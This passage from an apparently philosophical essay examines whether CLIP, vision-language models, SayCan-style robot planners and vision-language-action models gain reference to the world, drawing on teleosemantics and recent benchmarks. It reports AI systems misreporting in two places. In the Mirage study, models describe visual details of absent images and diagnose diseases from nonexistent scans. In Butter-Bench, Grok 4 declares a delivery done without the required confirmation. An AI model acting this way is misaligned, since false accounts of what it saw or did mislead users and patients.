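Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a bridge and their captions. Each photograph has a scaled similarity of 3 to its own caption and 1 to the other. The dog photograph is then matched to the right caption with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88, which gives a loss of −ln 0.88, or 0.127. Matching the bridge photograph to a caption, and each caption to a photograph, gives the same loss, so the loss for the batch is also 0.127. Training lowers this loss by moving each photograph's vector towards that of its own caption and away from that of the other.

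If a website had swapped the two captions, training would treat the bridge caption as the correct one for the dog photograph. That caption would have a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.127, and training would push the similarities in the opposite direction, about seven times as hard. CLIP is like the clerk's banana unit in this respect, because its training follows the captions regardless of what the photographs show.

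Real batches contain 32,768 pairs, so each image has 32,767 wrong captions. A network that gave every caption the same score would have a loss of about 10.4. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to matching, which they thought might be easier. The trained model can recognise objects without further training, by comparing a photograph's vector with the vectors of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, it was as accurate as the original ResNet-50, an earlier network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on.

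### Tracking dogs or matching captions?

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that CLIP's states carry information about the world, because people photographed real scenes and wrote captions about them. But they doubt that these states have world-involving functions, because training rewards CLIP only for matching images with captions, and they see no obvious pressure on it to track anything beyond what that requires. They grant CLIP a limited form of sensorimotor grounding, since it links word vectors to image vectors.

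The problem with this argument is that much the same description fits Othello-GPT. Coelho Mollo and Millière think Othello-GPT may still represent the board because tracking it is an efficient way to predict moves. So we should also ask whether tracking dogs is an efficient way for CLIP to match captions to images.

There is good reason to think that taking in image pixels lets a model refer to what the images show. A photograph of a black poodle asleep on a sofa and one of a brown terrier leaping for a frisbee have few pixels in common, but both captions are likely to include "dog". *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compares CLIP with SimCLR, which trains on images alone with a very similar loss. SimCLR pairs an image with altered copies of itself, such as a rotated copy, so a network learns to treat them as equivalent. CLIP pairs each image with a caption, so it learns to treat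 images as equivalent if people describe them in the same way. The poodle and terrier photographs both show a dog, which explains why both captions mention one.

The mathematics of the two kinds of training is also similar. A text model has the lowest possible loss when its output equals P(next token | text so far). With enough data and a flexible enough network, CLIP's loss is lowest when exp(*s*) is proportional to

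P(caption | image) / P(caption)

This ratio differs from 1 exactly when the image carries information, in Shea's sense, about the caption. Each formula relates one piece of data to another, and neither has a term for anything outside the data. But if training can still keep a state because that state tracks the board that explains the moves, it can also keep a state because that state tracks the dogs that explain the captions.

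Images with captions are in one way a better source than text alone, because a camera records what is in front of it whatever the photographer believes. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write that it is, and a model that reads only that person's text will learn the false belief. When someone photographs a dog and writes "dog" in the caption, the dog causes both the pattern of light in the photograph and, through the photographer, the word in the caption. Tracking whether a dog was present therefore helps CLIP connect the two.

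However, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that a network learns much less about sentence structure from matching images with captions than from predicting text. It can match most captions using coarse distinctions, because a batch that includes "a man chasing a dog" will rarely also include "a dog chasing a man".

Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, tested whether CLIP-type models match sentences to pictures using visual features that the sentences imply but don't mention. For example, a sentence about an eagle in the sky implies that its wings are spread, while one about an eagle in a nest implies that they are folded. All three versions of CLIP tested placed such sentences closer to the picture with the right shape. Only the largest version did so for colour, as with coffee that someone takes with or without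 milk. None did so for size, or for orientation, as with a baseball bat that a player is swinging or holding high. One possible explanation is that captions often say that a bird is flying but seldom say which way a bat is pointing. However, the tests for colour and orientation used only 12 and 24 sets of sentences and pictures. The results suggest that CLIP's states capture some visual distinctions and miss others, which is compatible with those states being about things such as eagles.

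A well-known result from CLIP shows why it is hard to say what its states are for. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This was a mistake if CLIP's function is to recognise objects, but a reasonable output if its function is to match images with captions, because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. CLIP may also have had one internal state that tracked the fruit and another that tracked the writing, with the writing having more influence on the result.

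Coelho Mollo and Millière can still consistently treat CLIP and Othello-GPT differently, because they limit the argument from pre-training to narrow domains with formal rules, and holiday photographs are not such a domain. Most text is not such a domain either, so by the same standard the argument supports CLIP no less than it supports a language model that has only learned to predict ordinary prose. They say only that it is doubtful whether CLIP has referential grounding and that CLIP is a poor candidate for it. To show that image input is not enough, they would need a model that takes in images but definitely lacks content about the world.

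### Connecting an image encoder to a frozen language model

Flamingo's developers kept its language model's weights fixed and inserted layers that feed in information from images. Simpler designs use a projector, a small network that converts vectors for image patches into vectors that the language model can process alongside those for words. Both the inserted layers and the projector are adapters. During training, the language model predicts the text that goes with an image. The training algorithm uses the language model's weights to calculate how the error depends on the adapter's weights, but changes only the adapter's weights.

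A miniature version has two weights. Suppose the frozen language model gives the word "dog" a probability of σ(2*z*), where σ is the banana unit's function and *z* is a number from the adapter. The adapter computes *z* = *ax*, where *x* is 1 if the encoder detects a dog and *a* is a weight that starts at 0. For the first photograph of a dog, the probability is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target. With a learning rate of 1, training raises *a* by 0.5 × 2, to 1, and leaves the language model's weight at 2. For the next photograph of a dog, the probability of "dog" is σ(2), or 0.88.

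Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when an adapter connects an image encoder to a frozen language model, the system inherits whatever referential grounding the language model had, and the adapter adds only sensorimotor grounding. They give Flamingo and LLaVA as examples, but LLaVA is a poor one because, according to *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), LLaVA and similar models usually keep the image encoder frozen and fine-tune the language model.

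Even when the language model is frozen, the argument can show only that images added nothing. If the model already represented the world, it is not a counterexample to the claim that image input is enough. The same reasoning applies to SayCan's robot body. The case against image input being enough therefore rests largely on CLIP, where the evidence is inconclusive.

An adapter may also add something, because its weights have a learning history even if the language model's do not change. In the miniature version, *z* carries information about whether the photograph shows a dog, the language model uses *z* to choose a word, and training raised *a* for this reason. The combined system may therefore be able to represent something the language model alone could not. A text-only model might represent dogs in general, but nothing in its input connects it to the particular dog in a new photograph.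 If training gave the adapter a general rule for responding to photographs, its response to the new photograph could be about that dog, just as a bee's first dance at 42.5 degrees is about a particular patch of flowers. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that training rewarded the adapter only for predicting captions, but they made the same objection to CLIP, and it has the same weakness here.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the language model also uses what the adapter supplies, in models where the image encoder and the language model both stayed frozen and only the projector was trained. On six visual tasks, the researchers compared the model's answers with what they could read directly from the encoder's vectors. In one task, the model has to say which of four dots in a second picture marks the same part of an animal as a dot in the first. To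 read the answer from the encoder, Fu and colleagues checked which of the four patches had the vector most similar to that of the first dot. They had to train an extra component only for the task of judging depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the encoder DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
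| Match the same part of two similar things | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match the same spot in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Find the picture in the same artistic style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the picture of a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

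Guessing would give 25% on the tasks with four dots and 50% on the depth and style tasks, so the full model often did no better than chance. Yet Fu and colleagues could still read the information needed for the tasks from the vectors in nearly all the language model's layers. Automatically adjusting the wording of the question made little difference. On most tasks, training the language model on 5,000 examples of the task helped more than making the same number of changes to the encoder or the projector.

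For these tasks, the states in the language model's layers carry information that the later layers don't use, so they meet the first condition of teleosemantics but not the second. Training on caption prediction had not rewarded the projector for putting the information in a form that the frozen language model could use. The models may still have used some information from the images, since models of this type are good at many tasks that draw on general knowledge.

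A vision-language model can also have trouble inheriting content from the language model inside it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many vision-language models are worse at recalling facts than their underlying language models. They attribute this to the model having to first form a representation of, say, the Eiffel Tower from the image, and then recall what it learned about the tower from text. So a language model may have states about the tower that a photograph of it fails to activate.

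### Training on images and text together

Kimi K2.5 began as a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The Kimi Team then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, so that the language model's own weights adapted to images. In preliminary experiments, the team kept the total amount of image data the same and varied when they introduced it. The visual reasoning score was 43.8 when images made up 10% of the data from the start, and 39.0 when they made up half of the data but were added only after 80% of the training was over.

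The next stage used text alone to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools. This was enough for it to work with images too, but it sometimes ignored them. The team therefore rewarded it for correct answers on tasks that required the image. The tasks were finding and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving scientific problems that the team had filtered to make sure they depended on a picture.

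Suppose a photograph shows three cups, and a model earns a reward of 1 for answering "three" and 0 for "four". This reward works like the one for a program that passes its tests. It depends on more than how people usually caption such photographs, and states that carry information about the number of cups help the model earn it. If the answer key comes from someone who counted the cups, that person has the same role as the worker who bit into the bananas. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from post-training applies here at least as well as it does to text.

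A drawing of three cups would earn the same reward as a photograph, so the model is rewarded for getting right what an image *shows*. In an ordinary photograph, this is also what was in front of the camera, so training on photographs could give an internal state the function of tracking real cups. With a computer-generated picture, there are no real cups to track. It doesn't follow that the model's states represent only depicted cups. People also recognise cups in drawings, and this doesn't mean that human vision represents only pictures.

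Training on images also changed how the model handled text. After training with rewards on visual tasks, its scores rose on two text-only tests, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The team suggests that practice in reading and counting from pictures made the model better calibrated on similar problems in text. A frozen language model couldn't improve this way, because its responses to text don't change. The improvement makes it hard to separate a jointly trained model into a language part that keeps its old content and a visual part that only connects to it.

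### Removing the images

Rewarding a model for correct answers can't select for states that track images unless the model needs the images to answer. Many questions that seem to be about images can be answered without them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six widely used tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images, so a model that scored 80% with them would typically score around 60% without them.

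The models' answers rarely mentioned that an image was missing. On a separate set of questions about absent images, the models Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked about brain scans, heart traces or skin photographs that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases more often than it called the results normal. Some of its diagnoses, such as heart attack and melanoma, would require urgent treatment.

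Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a model represents what is in an X-ray.

A model that can answer questions without images may still use the images when it has them, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms may still look at the X-ray. A fairer test needs questions that are hard to answer without looking. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 such questions about images and videos. One asks whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and another asks why a person stops running after a bus. Models had to answer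 in their own words, with no options to choose from. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. On the questions about still images, its score fell from 55.6% to 2.4% when the images were removed.

So GPT-6 Astra depended on the images for nearly all its correct answers. The difference from the earlier result probably comes more from the questions than from the newer model, since Guo and colleagues rejected about 85% of their initial questions. People scored 93.1%, so the model still missed a great deal. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from the models they tested and traced 53% to errors about what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, and 41% to errors about what a viewer has to infer.

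### Changing what the images show

Researchers can also test whether a model uses an image by changing a detail that the model could otherwise supply from memory. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to pictures of pumas and other mammals, a third leg to birds and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions. The five models they tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and on animals' legs it was 2.12%. About 76% of their answers matched general knowledge, such as that a puma has four legs. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models likewise keep their answer to a classic illusion after a change to the drawing has made that answer wrong.

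Such models still represent something in the pictures. To say "four" because pumas have four legs, a model has to recognise the puma, since the question did not name the animal. Vo and colleagues found further signs that the models were responding to what they recognised. When they removed the background of the altered pictures, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of answers based on general knowledge fell to about 35%. When they wrote the subject's name on the picture, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points.

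One would expect this mistake from the models' training. Nearly every photograph of a puma shows an animal with four legs. For these photographs, a state that tracks the kind of animal leads to the same answer as a state that tracks the number of visible legs, so rewarding the answer cannot favour one state over the other. The two states lead to different answers when the puma has five legs, and the models' answers suggest that the state tracking the kind of animal had more influence.

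Vo and colleagues found that the vectors from vision-language models' image encoders also contained information about the legs. Linear probes trained on these vectors counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the bias arises later, in the language model.

### Why a wrong answer need not mean missing content

Counting is a useful case because researchers have looked for the correct count in the activations of models that answer incorrectly. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, showed four small vision-language models pictures of one to nine objects. They trained one set of probes to predict the true number from the models' activations and another to predict the model's answer. Most kinds of probe did well at both. Probes could predict the true number from earlier layers than the model's answer, and the two sets relied on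 partly different directions in the activations.

To find out whether later layers use this information, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the activations of one model, InternVL2-1B. Let **w**(*n*) be the direction that a probe associates with the number *n*. If a picture showed five objects and the model answered "four", they added a multiple of

**w**(5) − **w**(4)

to the activations and let the computation continue. On pictures with varied shapes and colours, the model's accuracy rose from about 27% to as much as 46%. Random changes of the same size never helped, and larger ones made the model worse. This is evidence that later layers respond to the direction that the probe found. It isn't evidence that the model could have corrected itself, since the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction.

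Larger models show a similar gap between what their states contain and what they answer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found that the language model's layers improve on the information they receive from the image encoder. But on a third of the questions in a test about artistic style, the model had the information it needed and did not use it in its answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong.

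A teleosemanticist can describe these failures in three ways. If a state carries the right count but no later layer uses it, the state fails the condition of use and doesn't represent the count. If later layers do use it but general knowledge has a stronger influence on the answer, the state represents the count correctly and the error comes afterwards. If the state itself is wrong, it misrepresents the number of objects, provided it has the function of tracking that number. A wrong answer is compatible with all three, so we can't conclude from a wrong answer alone that a model has no content about what is in the picture. The results of El-Shangiti and colleagues favour the second description for at least some of InternVL2-1B's errors, because later layers were sensitive to the count.

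Failures can still count against a more specific claim. If a model's answers never changed with the number of objects in a picture, and changing its activations never altered the number it gave, we would have no reason to think that any of its states had the function of tracking number. The models in these experiments are not like that, and further training can improve them without changing the kind of input they receive. Models trained to count averaged 36.02% on the altered pictures of Vo and colleagues, about twice the score of the five leading models. *DepthLM* reports that fine-tuning with text labels for distances at a few points in each image was enough to teach vision-language models to judge depth well, with no change to their architecture.

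## Does connecting a language model to a robot give the model new reference?

Engineers usually have to train an adapter before a language model can use the output of an image encoder. But if a robot already responds to written commands, engineers can connect a language model to it without training anything new, because the model can write the commands. SayCan, which Google researchers built in 2022, is the standard example. Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to argue that a body alone adds nothing to what a language model's states are about.

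### How SayCan chooses an action

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues describe a mobile robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper, which they tested in an office kitchen and in a copy of that kitchen. The robot has a stock of skills, each of which performs a short task and has a label such as "find a sponge". When someone gives an instruction, two separate systems score every skill. The language model, a version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, computes how probable the label is as the next step of a written plan. A value function, which is a network that takes in the robot's camera image, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed at that moment. The robot performs the skill with the highest value of

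P(label | instruction and steps so far) × P(success | current scene and label)

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the sponge is out of view. With invented numbers, the scores for two of the skills might be:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The language model alone would have made the robot try to pick up a sponge it couldn't see. The combined system looks for one first, then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up might get 0.60 from the language model and 0.90 from the value function, for a product of 0.54. The process repeats until "done" has the highest product.

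Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. A plan counted as correct if two out of three raters agreed that its steps would carry out the instruction, and a task counted as done if two out of three agreed, after watching the robot, that it had carried out the instruction. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Version | Correct plan | Task done |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the kitchen | 84 | 74 |
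| Real kitchen | 81 | 60 |
| Without value functions | 67 | not reported |
| With FLAN, a smaller language model, in place of PaLM | 70 | 61 |

The value functions helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings. One was to put a can of Coke on the counter, starting from different stages of the task. The system planned 64% of the 11 instructions correctly with the value functions and 18% without them.

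### No outcome changes the language model

Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions separately from PaLM, rewarding each attempt at a skill with 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. They did not train PaLM any further for its work with the robot. Unlike the banana unit, PaLM receives no target from the robot's attempts, so nothing that happens in the kitchen changes its weights. If the robot dropped every sponge for a year, PaLM would still give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.40 for the same instruction and the same plan so far.

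PaLM receives no report when a step fails. The system adds each skill's label to the plan after the robot attempts it, whether or not it succeeded. If the gripper closes on air, the plan still lists "pick up the sponge", and PaLM scores the next step based on that plan. The value function's score may reflect that the gripper is empty, but the system multiplies that score by PaLM's outside the language model. Ahn and colleagues write that these functions "make the LLM aware of the current scene", but at most this is true of the combined system.

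PaLM does get a little information about the scene from the plan. If the first step is "pick up the sponge" rather than "find a sponge", the sponge was probably in view. By Shea's weak definition, PaLM's states therefore carry some information about this kitchen. But no training selected those states for carrying that information, so on a teleosemantic theory they don't represent the kitchen.

This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that connecting a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states refer to. If PaLM's training gave it states about sponges, they are still about sponges when it directs a robot. If its states were only about how people write the word "sponge", directing a robot doesn't make them about sponges. In the conclusion of their June 2025 draft, they go further and deny that SayCan's states are grounded at all, whereas in the 2023 version they said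 only that the states "might" not be. In a blog post written after the final version appeared, they return to the more modest claim that a language model "doesn't acquire new referential powers merely because another subsystem moves through the world".

Their argument supports only the modest claim. The stronger one could still be true of PaLM for another reason. The version in SayCan had learned only to predict text, so the argument from people's ratings doesn't apply to it, and a kitchen, unlike Othello, is not a narrow domain with formal rules. PaLM may therefore have had no states about sponges before it was connected to the robot. But that would be because of its training, and a chatbot with better training would keep the content it already had when connected to the same robot.

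### Planners that receive camera images

Many newer robots keep SayCan's split between planning and movement but give the planner images. Google DeepMind (2025) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as a planner that writes an instruction for each step, passes it to a separate model that produces the movements, and estimates its own progress. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a successor, ER 2, for tasks that last several minutes and for robots that work in teams. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, ER 2 can leave the movements to "any given" action model.

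Developers of such planners often train them further on robotics data, so the argument about PaLM doesn't apply to them unchanged. The extra training might give a planner new content, depending on what it rewards. That possibility doesn't extend to connecting the finished planner to another robot, because if the planner can work with any action model, it can work with one whose successes and failures had no part in its training.

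*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general models direct a robot. The robot was a wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner, simple enough to need no action model. The language model chose commands such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending someone a message. Each model attempted six tasks related to delivering butter, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 40% of its attempts, and GPT-5 succeeded in 30%. Three people who operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance, averaged 95%.

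In one task, the person waiting for the butter had moved from the place marked on the map. The robot was supposed to notice this and ask where the person was, but every model failed every time. In another task, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and went back to its charging dock six seconds later.

These scores are from October 2025 and are weak evidence about newer models. They also don't show whether a model's states refer to things in the world, since a robot that takes butter to an empty office may well have a state that is about the right person but wrong about where that person is. An accident during testing is better evidence. A model drove the robot down some stairs, and models began to avoid stairs only after the researchers stated in the prompt that the robot had wheels, so being connected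 to a wheeled robot had not been enough.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for robotics did not help with these tasks. The comparison is not quite fair, because ER 1.5 responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash and so may derive from Flash rather than Pro.

### Could the robot as a whole represent more than its language model?

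In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan distinguishes a language model from the larger system that contains it. The model itself still predicts sequences of words, and connecting it to a robot gives it no more access to the world than it had before. But the words that PaLM scores link what the robot sees to what it does next, and Shanahan allows that someone could call them grounded for that reason. Perhaps the whole robot represents the kitchen, and Coelho Mollo and Millière should look for new reference there rather than in the language model.

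Their own theory gives this objection some support. The value function's 0.80 for "find a sponge" meets all three conditions. It carries information about whether the robot would succeed, the system uses it to choose an action, and training shaped it by rewarding success. The reward depended on raters who watched a video of each attempt, but they were judging what the robot had done, much as the worker in the first packing shed judged the banana. So SayCan contains states about the scene in front of it, and the claim that its states are not grounded at all is wrong if it covers the whole system.

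The product, 0.24, is harder to classify. No training rewarded it, because Ahn and colleagues chose the multiplication themselves. They reasoned that a skill helps only if it is the right step and it succeeds. On Shea's view, a function that comes from a designer's intentions gives only derived content. But a combination can also get content from its parts, as a sentence does from its words. If PaLM's score is about which steps help with a spill and the value function's score is about which steps would work here, the product can be about both, which neither score is on its own.

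Connecting PaLM to a robot in this way doesn't give the model any new reference. PaLM is like a passenger who reads directions from a map without ever looking up, while the driver watches the road and ignores any direction that would take the car into a river. Together they keep track of the way to the hotel, but the passenger learns nothing about the road.

Ahn and colleagues found that the robot did better with PaLM than with FLAN. An engineer who keeps PaLM for that reason has selected it for its effect in a kitchen, so someone might reply that selection did act on the combination. But the engineer is choosing between two finished models, which explains why PaLM is in the robot but not why it has any particular internal state.

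Shanahan warns against saying that such a robot knows there is a cup within reach, because its model learned language from text alone and uses only a tiny part of it. His warning is about knowledge and belief, which require more than content. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open what bears the content in such systems. They suggest that it could be the base model, a planning module or the temporary state of the whole system, and that different parts may acquire content through different histories.

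### Referring to this particular cup

The map reader's situation changes once the driver says "there's a church on the left". Similarly, a planner that receives camera reports may be able to refer to something it couldn't before, such as the cup now on the counter.

PaLM had no such reports in SayCan. If it was asked to plan how to fetch a cup, it would have computed the same first scores whichever cup was on the counter. The rest of the system determined which cup the gripper closed on. In *Butter-Bench*, the photos went into the model's prompt. One task was to work out which of three packages contained butter. GPT-5 took a photo, moved the robot 20 centimetres closer, and reported that the butter was probably in the paper grocery bag with a sticker about chilling perishables. If the sticker had been on the cardboard box, the photo would have produced different internal states in the model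 and presumably a different answer.

GPT-5's training ended before anyone put that bag on the floor, so training cannot have selected a state for tracking it. But a general rule for responding to photos could cover the bag, as the bees' rule covers new dances. Suppose someone swaps the bag for an identical one before the next photo. The model's activations could be the same, but they would now be about the second bag. Learning history can explain why a state of this type is about whatever bag is in view, and the light reaching the camera determines which bag that is.

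The word "here" works in a similar way. A traveller who learned it as a child can use it to refer to Lima on her first day there, without learning it again. So a planner can have new things to refer to without having new referential powers, which is consistent with Coelho Mollo and Millière's modest claim. But the connection still makes a difference to reference, because no state of the model was about that bag before the camera was running.

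This depends on the bag itself producing the state. Shanahan points out that a vision-language model may write "dog" because the picture shows a kennel. A model that writes "cup" because it detects a saucer has inferred that there is a cup somewhere without picking one out.

Reference of this kind doesn't require a robot body. A fixed camera could supply the photo, and a text-only model could receive a written report from an object detector, much as someone on the phone can ask about a cup that a friend has just described. A body lets the model go back for another look, though this takes some skill. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag and turned the robot to see it better. It overshot, turned back too far, wrote "I'm lost! Time to go back to base" and never answered.

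### Learning within a prompt

Ahn and colleagues describe an extension of SayCan, called Inner Monologue, that does report failures. It adds text to the prompt from success detectors, scene descriptions or people's comments. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) presents it as a way to extend language models' reasoning to planning for robots and interacting with their surroundings. Such reports can change what a model does next without changing its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this in-context learning is real learning and may select states with world-involving functions during a single run.

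They cite research that relates in-context learning to gradient descent. A small case shows the connection. Let *x* be 1 if a robot grasps a cup from above and −1 if it grasps from the side, and let *y* be 1 for success and −1 for failure. Suppose that grasping from the side has failed and grasping from above has worked. To predict *y* as *wx*, gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from a weight of 0 and taking one step with a learning rate of 0.5, gives

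*w* = 0.5 × [ (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) ] = 1

The prediction is then success from above and failure from the side. A network can get the same result with its weights fixed. Attention is the operation by which one token's vector takes in information from others, and a simple form of it can multiply each earlier outcome by the similarity between that attempt and the new one, then add up the results:

prediction = 0.5 × [ (−1)(−1 × *x*) + (1)(1 × *x*) ] = *x*

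This is also 1 from above and −1 from the side. The match is exact for simplified networks like this one. It is less clear whether large language models learn from their prompts in the same way.

Suppose they do something similar. The robot now tends to grasp from above because this worked, which seems to fit Shea's definition of a function acquired through learning. The reports also have to depend on what happened to the cup. If a faulty detector recorded "success" after every attempt, the prediction would follow the detector's output, just as the unit in the second packing shed followed the labels.

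However, a simpler description is that the language model may have learned during training how to use reports of success and failure, and now applies that ability to each new report. Similarly, a cook who finds a note that the left burner is broken will use the right one, but the note hasn't selected anything in the cook, who already knew how to act on notes. The failed attempt also stays in the prompt next to the successful one, whereas selection would normally remove or weaken it. The simpler description seems enough for one or two reports. The case for selection is stronger when a model goes through many attempts and ends up with a strategy that isn't in any single report.

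Any function that arises like this is short-lived. Sharrock and colleagues cleared the prompt between tasks, which erased whatever a model had learned about the building. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence and take it as a sign that AI systems may fix reference partly in different ways from animals. They doubt that SayCan's own prompt could play such a role, since it consists of examples of goals broken into steps and doesn't need to be factually accurate. A robot isn't necessary here either, because a chatbot's prompt contains the same kind of report when someone asks how to fix a dripping tap and types "that didn't work" after the first suggestion.

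### Searle's robot

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle considered a similar case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined being locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, and answering written Chinese questions by following a rulebook in English. His answers might pass for a native speaker's, but he would understand none of them. He concluded that a computer doesn't understand a language merely by running a program. Some critics replied that the computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a camera and limbs, an argument Searle called the robot reply.

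Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the motors move, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching symbols by rule. He added that people who make the robot reply already concede that thinking involves causal relations with the world as well as the manipulation of symbols.

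PaLM's position in SayCan is much like Searle's in the robot, and Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar verdict about PaLM. But they ask what internal states are about, whereas Searle asked about understanding, which they complain he left unexplained. Their reasons also differ from his. Searle's argument applies to every program, whatever its history, and he meant it to cover neural networks too. Harnad objected in 1990 to hooking up finished symbol systems, and he extends that objection to language models in his blog post *“Body Awareness”?*. He denies that anyone can ground a language model "top-down" by adding a robot's connections to it afterwards.

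The difference matters if someone rewrites a few lines of the rulebook each time the robot drops a cup, and keeps the lines that were in use when it held on. Searle would still understand nothing, which for him settles the question. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to reconsider, since some of the symbols might now be in the rulebook because of what they indicate about cups.

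## What changes when a model is trained on robot actions?

In SayCan, nothing the robot did could change PaLM's weights. By contrast, a vision-language-action model is a single network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into movements, which changes the weights it uses for language. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series as models whose training "actually couples perception, action, and success". They hold that such training plausibly gives internal states new world-involving functions. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards, and much of it rewards only copying a person.

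### From camera images to movements

Google announced RT-2, the first well-known model of this kind, in July 2023. Google started with a model that could already read images and text, and trained it to output robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance for robotics to GPT-3's for language models.

It could do this because a movement can be written as a series of tokens. Each movement consists of several numbers, such as how far the gripper moves in each direction and how far it closes. Developers divide the range of each number into bins and give every bin a token. If a demonstrator moved the gripper 3 cm forward and the model gave the token for "3 cm forward" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, as it would be for a word. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, also works this way.

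Generating movements as tokens is slow. If each movement has seven numbers, with one token per number, and the robot makes 50 movements a second, one second of activity takes 350 tokens. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with a compressed code, the π0-FAST model needs about three quarters of a second to plan one second of movement. Most models in the π series therefore have an action expert, a smaller network that reads the activations of the main network, or backbone, and produces a series of movements at once.

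The action expert learns to remove noise from recorded movements. Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm and the training algorithm draws the random number −2 as noise. The algorithm mixes the two, say half and half, which gives 1. From this mixture, the expert is trained to predict the noise minus the movement, here −2 − 4 = −6. When the robot runs, the expert starts from random numbers and subtracts its predictions in a few small steps. Starting from −2, a perfect expert would arrive at −2 − (−6) = 4.

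*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model. Its backbone is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, and its action expert has 860 million. The model takes in images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and plans 50 movements at a time. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other developers, who can train them further on data from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

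*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's newest model, which dates from November, as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot running the model sorted metal brackets into trays with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The model learned from real demonstrations and thousands of simulated practice scenes, according to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. Practice in simulation can mean either copying a demonstration or earning a reward for the result, so we can't tell from the robot's success in the factory which of the two shaped the model's states.

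### Copying a demonstrator

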